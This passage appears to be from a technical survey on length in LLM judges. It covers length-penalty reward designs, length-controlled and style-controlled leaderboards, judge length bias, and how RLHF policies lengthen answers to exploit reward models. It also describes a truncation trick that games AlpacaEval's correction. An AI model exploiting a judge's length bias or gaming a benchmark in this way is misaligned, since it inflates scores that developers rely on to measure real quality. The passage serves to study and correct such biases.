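The paper's own method, CARE, decides for each question whether to reward longer or shorter answers. It sorts a group of answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward is c + L/L_max if the longer half is more accurate and c − L/L_max if the shorter half is. If they tie, the reward has no length term. CARE gained up to 4 points over GRPO on a 2026 mathematics competition, and Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens than before training.

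This comparison would be noisy for a judge. If a judge is right half the time on some pair and length makes no difference, eight verdicts split into two halves of four would tie only 27% of the time. In the other 73% of groups, CARE would reward or penalize length by chance. These errors should cancel out over many groups but would still make training less stable.

### Fixed limits and penalties on correct answers

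The simplest tool is a fixed limit. *DLER* (2025) describes the version that developers use in training, which gives a reward of 0 to any response over the limit and a reward of c to the rest. MR. Judge and JudgeLRM's length term both penalized judges at such a limit. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, a correct verdict earns the same reward after 100 tokens as after 1,000, so the reward doesn't directly discourage padding within the limit. Training at one limit may also make a model less able to use a higher one later. *Budget Internalization* (2026) mentions this trade-off in its subtitle.

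A penalty on correct answers reaches every length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the basic form as

c × (1 − γL),

where γ is a small number. If γ is 0.0001, a right answer earns 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0.7 after 3,000, while a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Unlike the minus-length reward, this formula never pays a model for being wrong quickly. The same paper reports that mixing a length penalty with correctness in this way often lowers accuracy all the same.

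Li and colleagues show one reason with a group of six outputs, three of them right. The penalty in their example is c × (1 − s), where s runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how long an answer is compared with the other right answers in its group:

| Output | Tokens | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| Right | 2,500 | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +1.14 |
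| Right | 4,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Wrong (three) | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

The longest right answer still has a higher reward than any wrong one, but GRPO compares it with the group's average of about 0.25, so its advantage falls from +1 to −0.17. Training now makes a correct line of reasoning less likely, and if the problem needs 4,000 tokens, the model loses a method that works.

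Whether this happens in a judge depends on how often the judge is right. In a group of eight verdicts on one pair, where only one of the correct traces is long enough to be penalized, a penalty above 0.14 gives that trace a negative advantage if seven verdicts are right. If four are right, the penalty must exceed 0.57. A modest penalty therefore discourages long traces mainly on pairs that the judge nearly always gets right, where brevity is least risky. A penalty as heavy as the one in the table also discourages them on pairs that are hard for the judge.

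Li and colleagues' method, DRPO, compares right answers only with one another. Each gets a weight proportional to exp((1 − L/C)/λ), where L is the answer's length, C is the maximum length and λ controls how strongly the method favors short answers. With C at 8,000 and λ at 0.5, the three right answers above would get weights of 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73, all positive. On grade-school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 77% less and lost 1.1% of its performance, while the closest competing method cut length by 68% and lost 4.3%.

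The ICML study gives a reason to be cautious about that advantage. Models trained with DRPO or either of two other penalties showed much the same relationship between length and accuracy, so the length a model ends up with may matter more than the penalty used to reach it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO and adjust the weight of the penalty for each group instead. They penalize only the right answers that exceed an estimated best length, and they set the weight to

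(share of wrong answers) / (mean length term − lowest length term).

The length term is 0 for most outputs and negative for correct ones that are too long. Its weight is set so that the longest correct answer has an advantage of exactly zero. The reported results include length cuts of up to 52.6% along with higher accuracy. As printed, though, the formula gives a weight of zero when every answer in the group is correct, so the penalty would not push the model to shorten its answers on the easiest cases. If a judge gets all eight answers right on most of its training pairs, the penalty would apply to only a minority of them.

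A badly designed length reward can do serious harm to a model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) tested three ways of controlling the reasoning length of a model trained with a judge. Rewarding the shortest trace drove reasoning to zero. A ramp that pushed length from both sides shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The final design used a one-sided penalty, which sets no target length.

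### A length target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each training problem, with a target T drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, was

c − α × |T − L|,

with α at 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. They then trained a second version, L1-Max, for users who want a ceiling:

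c × clip(α × (T − L) + 0.5),

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer that lands exactly on the ceiling earns 0.5. With the same α, it earns the full 1 if it finishes about 1,670 tokens early and nothing if it runs over by that much.

L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1 on targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. S1 interrupts a model at the limit or makes it continue by inserting the word "Wait". A model can lose that much accuracy when a program cuts it off, compared with one that has learned to keep to the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck put L1's error in length at about 3% on mathematics and 20% to 40% on other subjects. These are errors in the average length, so responses that are too long can cancel out those that are too short.

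For a judge, L1-Exact has the same weakness as the target-constrained penalty in the Netflix study, because it rewards reaching the target length whether the verdict is right or wrong. L1-Max rewards only correct verdicts and gives no reward for added length. A judge trained with L1-Max could give quick verdicts when filtering data and reason longer for a final evaluation, and a developer could test several lengths without training a separate judge for each.

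### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A fixed penalty charges the same for 1,000 tokens on an easy question as on a hard one. ALP, one of the penalties in the ICML study, scales the charge by how often the model is right:

c − β × L × max(p, 1/G),

where p is the share of right answers in the group and G is the size of the group. With G at 8 and β at 0.0001, a 1,000-token answer costs 0.1 if all eight answers are right and 0.0125 if only one is.

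Guessing narrows that range for a judge. It will still be right about half the time on pairs it can't judge at all, so the average penalty for 1,000 tokens on these pairs is about 0.05. The penalty on the hardest pairs is therefore reduced by only half, instead of seven-eighths. It is smallest on pairs the judge consistently gets wrong, for example because it always prefers the more detailed answer, and *To Think or Not to Think* suggests that longer reasoning helps little in cases like these.

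Some methods adjust the length of reasoning while the model is running. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DyCon* that a simple linear formula could use a model's internal activations to estimate how much reasoning was left. When the estimate is low, their program reduces the probability of words that signal reconsideration. On six tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, this cut token use by 16% to 39% with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. These tests covered problem solving. A judge might need a new formula, because reasoning that compares two answers is structured differently from reasoning that works toward a solution.

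### What developers have tried on judges

L1, ALP, DRPO and SmartThinker all come from work on problem solvers, and no published pairwise judge appears to use any of them. The best evidence on judges concerns adaptive reasoning, where the judge reasons at length only on some comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' router chooses those comparisons with a separate small network, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* builds the choice into the judge itself.

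The judge first learns to give its verdict as a single token, A or B. It then learns through GRPO to reason before the verdict whenever the word "tie" appears at the end of its prompt. In use, a program reads the probabilities of A and B and adds "tie" only when two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the two probabilities. The other falls when the judge gives noticeable probability to tokens other than A and B. The threshold for each is its average on training pairs that the judge got right. The table shows accuracy for the eight-billion-parameter version:

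| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Tokens saved by reasoning only when unsure | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

Selective reasoning performed as well as constant reasoning, and it saved the most reasoning on the easiest test. But a confident one-token verdict may only reflect position bias, in which case the judge would skip reasoning where it might have helped. Developers should check for this by getting the one-token verdict with the answers in both orders.

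The order of training mattered too. A four-billion-parameter version that skipped the one-token stage often failed to reach a definite verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1%, compared with 69.4% for the version trained on both stages.

Explicit length rewards have reached safety classifiers, which resemble judges in that they label prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained one with the reward

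(s − 1) / min(ℓ, β)²,

where s is 1 if both labels are right and 0.5 if one is, ℓ is the length as a share of the maximum, and β is a cutoff. When both labels are right, the reward is 0 at any length, so the formula never encourages a correct classifier to be brief. When one label is wrong, the reward is −50 at a tenth of the maximum length but only −2 at half of it, provided that β is at least 0.5.

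Under GRPO, such a reward can backfire in the opposite way to the DRPO example. Suppose six of eight outputs are fully right and get a reward of 0, a short half-wrong output gets −50, and a long half-wrong output gets −2. The average is −6.5, so the long output gets an advantage of +0.27 despite its wrong label, not far below the +0.40 for the right ones. A lower cutoff would prevent this. The token-saving version of the classifier lost 1.3 to 1.6 points of F1 on harmful prompts, almost entirely on images. On text alone, it lost at most 0.3 points.

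*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) used a reward that peaks at a target length,

sin(πL / 2L_best),

together with a second term that falls from 1 to 0 as three-word sequences repeat. The second term is there to stop the classifier from reaching the target by repeating itself, though paraphrased filler would pass. The sine also needs a cap. As printed, it falls to −1 at three times the target but climbs back to its full value at five times.

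Classifiers may need very little reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on one-sentence explanations, averaging 15 tokens, did about as well as those trained on full traces. This result fits the weak effect of reasoning on safety comparisons in the earlier tests and suggests setting a separate length limit for each subject.

### Choosing a judge's limit

A developer can choose a limit by plotting accuracy against length on comparisons that the judge hasn't seen in training. *PlaylistEval* (2026) did this for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as a judge working from very long videos, using the model's four reasoning settings:

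| Setting | Output tokens | Accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% | $8.26 |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% | $8.79 |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% | $9.11 |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% | $9.50 |

The first 671 extra tokens added 7.5 points, and the next 913 added half a point. "Low" is therefore the sensible choice here, although the savings are small because each verdict requires 84,000 input tokens. For a judge that reads two short chat answers, output would make up most of the cost.

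A developer with an open model can draw a finer curve. *LLM Complexity* (2026) generates one long trace per problem, cuts it at each limit from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and prompts for an answer each time. All the answers to a problem come from the same trace, so variation between samples can't create a difference between limits. Prompting for a verdict after the cut is essential because a judge can otherwise run out of tokens before giving one, as judges that always reason did under a 10-token limit in *SLMJury* (2026).

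Scoring unfinished answers as wrong can distort the whole curve of accuracy against token limit. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B had not finished 59.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper reports accuracy on all questions, on those each model finished, and on those every model finished. Accuracy on the questions each model finished overstates its ability, because those questions tend to be easier. A developer comparing limits for one judge can measure accuracy on the pairs that the judge finishes at every limit.

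Here is an invented curve for 2,000 held-out pairs, half in each order. The last two columns compare each limit with the highest one:

| Limit | Average tokens used | Accuracy | Right only at this limit | Right only at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 245 | 76.0% | 60 | 220 |
| 500 | 450 | 82.0% | 70 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 84.4% | 58 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 820 | 84.2% | 34 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 860 | 84.0% | – | – |

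Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 1 point. With a 1,000-token limit, the judge scores 0.4 points higher than with the original 4,000-token limit, with a standard error of √(58 + 50)/2,000, or about 0.5 points. Its true loss is unlikely to exceed 0.6 points, so the 1,000-token limit is acceptable. With a 500-token limit, the judge scores 2 points lower than with the original, which is too large a loss. Having the highest score is a weaker reason to choose 1,000 tokens, because the lead over 4,000 is smaller than the standard error. The new limit is a quarter of the original but saves only 20% of the tokens, because most traces were already shorter than 1,000 tokens.

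Counts of changed verdicts matter even when accuracy stays flat. In *OpenTWBench* (2026), doubling the limit on hard legal and accounting questions to 16,384 tokens changed accuracy by 0.21%, well within the margin of error, and took 1.72 times as long. With the larger limit, 130 questions gained a readable answer and another 103 lost theirs. Only 8% of the responses that hit the limit were repetition loops. Most went back and forth between readings of a statute without settling on one, which a still higher limit is unlikely to fix.

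The developer should draw a separate curve for each subject, choose the limits, and then measure accuracy on a second set of pairs, because accuracy measured on the set used to choose the limits will be slightly too high. If there is money for more training, the developer should then train one judge at the chosen limit and another at a shorter limit. A judge trained to finish in 500 tokens may do much better than the 82.0% in the table.

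*Reward Reasoning Model*, *RM-R1* and Think-RM each tested part of this procedure on judges, but no published study appears to have applied all of it to a single judge, from plotting the curve to retraining at the chosen length.

When the prompt changes, the curve of score against reasoning length needs to be measured again. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a search for a prompt that would help a judge notice missing information in clinical notes written by AI. The researchers tested every candidate with reasoning turned off. When they later ran the chosen prompt, unchanged, with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens, its score on 151 pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669. A prompt that asks for a careful check of each detail may look useless until the judge has enough room to carry it out, so the search could have rejected better prompts.

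## Correcting for the length of the answers being judged

Many judges tend to pick the longer of two answers. When such a judge ranks chatbots, a developer can raise a model's score by telling the model to write more. A policy trained on rewards from such a judge can also learn to write longer answers.

### When a preference for longer answers is a bias

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them doesn't necessarily have a length bias, meaning a preference for length beyond what quality warrants. Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. "Boil some vinegar in it" is correct. An answer that adds the proportions and a reminder to rinse the kettle is more useful, and a judge should prefer it. An equally long answer that instead adds the history of kettles shouldn't beat the short one, but counting how often the judge picks the longer answer doesn't distinguish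 the two cases.

Here are two invented judges with 200 labeled pairs:

| | Longer answer is better (130 pairs) | Shorter answer is better (70 pairs) | How often it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Right on 130 (100%) | Right on 70 (100%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Judge 2 | Right on 91 (70%) | Right on 31 (44%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

Both judges pick the longer answer 65% of the time, but only the second has a length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias as accuracy when the better answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. The bias is 0 for the first judge and 26 points for the second. The paper reports a gap of 32.9 points for GPT-4o when judging answers to questions about images.

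One weakness of the measure is that the two groups of pairs may not be equally hard. A short right answer is often paired with a long wrong one full of plausible detail, and a judge might struggle with such pairs even if it ignored length. The measure also needs a label for every pair, which most open-ended chat data doesn't have.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The original method for unlabeled data comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In the AlpacaEval benchmark, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

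Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for each prompt:

logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), m is the tested model, b is the baseline and x is the prompt. The formula has three terms:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
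- **Length:** ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the preference. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the gap grows.
- **Prompt:** γₓ is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

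To get the *length-controlled win rate*, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt and take the average.

Suppose two models are equally good and the prompt favors neither, so the model and prompt terms are both zero. One model writes longer answers, which gives it a length term of 0.8. Its raw win rate is logistic(0.8), or 69%. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to logistic(0), or 50%. If the wordier model were weaker, with a model term of −0.4, its raw win rate would be 60% and its length-controlled win rate would be 40%.

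The tanh function limits how much a model can gain by writing longer answers. If φ is 1.05, the length term is 0.8 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Doubling that gap raises the term to only 1.01 and the win rate from 69% to 73%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

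### Tests of the correction

To see how easily a model could manipulate the score, the researchers asked several models to answer with as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
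| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to about 10 and nearly eliminated Mixtral's, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one, down from 15. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in points, though it shrank relative to the model's average score. Some of the remaining difference may reflect better answers, because asking for detail can improve an answer's content.

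Controlling for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4, with answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in AlpacaEval's ranking, while an open model with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell eight places.

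A developer could exploit this method by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they would lose and leaving the winning ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

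They also tested two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. The truncation trick raised that score by 40.8 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The trick raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the score had a lower correlation with Chatbot Arena (0.96) and no longer has the properties of a win rate.

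### Matching lengths before the comparison

A regression corrects verdicts after the judge has compared answers of unequal length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead give the judge answers of similar length. They divide an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

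Their experiments suggest that the GPT-4 judge responded mainly to the information in an answer. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against ordinary GPT-4 answers fell below 50%. Asking GPT-4 for more detailed answers raised their win rate, and asking for brief ones lowered it. The judge still made mistakes. On a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose a redundant answer of roughly 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

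Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers for each AlpacaEval prompt: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length band. Hu and colleagues tested this with three sets of GPT-4 answers and had people make the same comparisons. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
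|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched references, the judge came within about one point of the human win rate every time. The length-controlled win rate differed from the human rate with the original references by up to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable. But that comparison is unfair, because a length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal length, while the human judges saw answers of unequal length. The human rates with matched references are a better comparison, and the length-controlled rates differ from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Matching still gets closer to the human rates, but by a much smaller margin.

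Matching by length is imperfect because a 40-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same band, so a short answer may still be compared with a much longer one. Hu and colleagues also warn that forcing a reference to a set length can change its quality. If a question needs only 50 words, a 900-word reference will be padded, and a padded answer will seem good by comparison.

### Style control

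Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, which length and formatting can also sway. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a later posting of the same article. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a strength for each model. Style control adds terms for differences in answer length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists, so that the model strengths reflect what those differences don't explain.

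The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token gap gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these two gaps alike.

Length had a much larger effect than any other style feature. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first on hard prompts.

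### How recent judges treat longer answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that separate length from completeness. In 50 *expansion* pairs, a model rewrote an answer to add elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. In 25 *truncation* pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete.

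| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step prompt | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. All five usually recognized the complete answer in the truncation pairs, so the judges that favored longer answers could also detect when the length was useful. With only 50 expansion pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias.

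Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict moved four of the five scores toward the longer answer and left the fifth unchanged. Jayarao and colleagues had found the opposite with Qwen3, which became more consistent under padding when it reasoned. The tasks may explain the difference. In Jayarao's task the padded answer was the worse one, so careful checking could expose its faults, while the answers in Soumik's pairs differed only in elaboration.

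In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 a preference for the longer answer was a preference for the original rather than for padding. The tests date from April to June 2025, and stronger judges have since replaced these models.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues studied summaries that differed naturally in length. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, although winning summaries were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones.

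The researchers then set each summary's target length at 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of the target. Revision was necessary because one model's first drafts met the target only 7% of the time, and even the best model's only 60%. With lengths controlled this way, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average length gap between winners and losers fell to about one word.

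Much of the original preference therefore correlated with length, but the study can't show how much of it was bias, because it has no human labels and the longer drafts may have covered more of the article. The revisions also changed the summaries' content.

Once the two summaries were equal in length and the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Most judges favored the summary next to the article. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and having the judge analyze each summary before comparing them reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. It also led to fewer decisions, with the same summary winning in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

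### Biases that remain at equal length

Controlling for length doesn't stop a judge from rewarding a wrong answer for being detailed. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when that answer was correct and 26.3% when it was wrong, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points. For such pairs, it ranged from 26 to 45.5 points across four judges and two benchmarks.

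Their remedy has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference and compare each answer with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and cut its length bias from 32.9 points to 20.3, with no explicit correction for length. In a simpler version, the judge writes its own answer first and uses that as the reference. This cut the length bias further, to 16.9 points, but accuracy fell to 65.1%, slightly below the original 66.5%.

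Formatting can matter more than length. When Soumik gave judges the same content both as plain prose and with headers, lists and bold text, four of the five strongly favored the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found more generally that judge models weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety.

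### Whether the correction removes real quality

The regression accounts for an answer's length but not the reason for it. If a model's long answers win because they contain more useful content, the regression attributes those wins to length, and setting the length term to zero removes a real advantage. In the worked example, suppose 0.5 of the 0.8 came from useful content and 0.3 from the judge's bias. A fair win rate would be logistic(0.5), or 62%. The raw rate of 69% is then 7 points too high, and the controlled rate of 50% is 12 points too low.

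Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in style control. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A textbook chapter published by Manning goes further, arguing that style is intertwined with information and that a model that is more fun to use provides real value.

The best evidence against this objection is that the correction improved agreement with Chatbot Arena. Its voters were free to reward length, so if the correction had mostly removed things people value, agreement should have fallen. The improvement suggests that AlpacaEval's judge liked length more than people did. But in the human study by Hu and colleagues, moving from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points among people and 50 points with the judge, so people preferred the detailed answers as strongly as the judge did.

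Some improvements that come with longer answers remain after controlling for length. Hu and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model before and after preference training, which lengthened its answers from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the original references and by 7.0 points against length-matched ones.

The correction also has a practical justification. If one sentence in a prompt can move a model's score by 41 points, the ranking depends heavily on how developers write their prompts, even if some of those points reflect better answers. Dubois and colleagues present equal length as a simplifying assumption, so a length-controlled win rate is a useful comparison but not a complete measure of quality.

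Measuring how much of a length effect is bias requires an experiment that changes length while holding content fixed. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomized trials of this kind, and Soumik's expansion pairs are a small example. Until a developer has such evidence, reporting both the raw and the controlled win rates is safest. If longer answers win partly because of useful content and partly because of bias, the fair win rate lies between the two, as the 62% does in the example.

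A benchmark can also report length separately. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a question about the capital of Australia or a request for a one-line command. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each and counted how many characters a model used beyond it. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by a factor of about ten. This works because the prompts have an obvious shortest answer, unlike a request for career advice.

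### What leaderboards do now

Leaderboards based on human votes now commonly include style in the regression. Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search models in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This implies that style control was already the default on other leaderboards. Arena has also developed a control for how positive an answer sounds, with the same warning that positivity and quality may go together.

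In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for text, vision, search and document models, after it began collecting votes in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard from September 2025 that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

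These leaderboards correct human votes for length. A developer who uses a language model as the judge can use the same method but not the same coefficients, because those measure how much length sways human voters. The developer has to estimate the length term from the judge's own verdicts and re-estimate it whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

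## Training other models on the scores of a reasoning judge

A developer uses the scores of a judge that no longer changes to train the policy, which is the model that writes the answers. Every update moves the policy toward the answers the judge rated highly, so the developer can't correct for the judge's length bias afterward, as a leaderboard can once the verdicts are in.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

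Suppose a policy answers the question about limescale in a kettle four times, in 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. The answers are equally good, but the judge scores them 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A preference for length one-tenth as strong would give the same advantages, because nothing else separates the answers. The same applies to the small length bonus in JudgeLRM.

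In most groups the answers also differ in quality, so length has less influence. If the correlation between an answer's length and its advantage is only 0.1, and both are roughly normally distributed, the judge gives the longer of two answers the higher score about 53% of the time. A test on 500 pairs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and could easily miss so small an effect.

Training can still magnify the preference for length. Quality differences unrelated to length favor longer answers in some groups and shorter ones in others, so their effects on length largely cancel out. The preference for length favors longer answers every time, so its effect accumulates. As a simple model, suppose that each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.01A), where A is its advantage, that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and that A rises by 0.1 on average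 for each standard deviation of length. The average length then rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.1 tokens, per update, which adds 120 tokens after 1,200 updates. A KL term or a length penalty can slow this growth, and some of it may be an improvement if the longer answers are better.

### Length in early training from human feedback

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from this kind of training came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, using reward models that output only a number. The preference data came from general questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack), and conversations with artificially generated better and worse replies (RLCD).

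To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the outputs into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. They also trained policies with no reward model at all, paying only for length. That reward was 1 − |L/T − 1|, which peaks when the length L equals a target T. The win rates are against the model before training:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
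|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer outputs, with an estimated 2% coming from other changes. That estimate is uncertain because few outputs after training were as short as those before it. In a run with a stronger KL term, which kept outputs closer to their original lengths, the estimate was 15%.

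The last two rows are the best-known result. Policies trained with a reward based only on length won about as often as those trained with a reward learned from preferences. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored longer text, but that bias can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote shorter answers than those chosen by picking the longest of eight outputs from the untrained model (118 tokens against 141), yet it won more often (56% against 48%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to lengthen its answers with description. Without that term, the win rate of length-only training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

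The preference for length grew at each stage. The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, and the WebGPT policy's answers then more than doubled in length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had apparently learned little from that data besides length.

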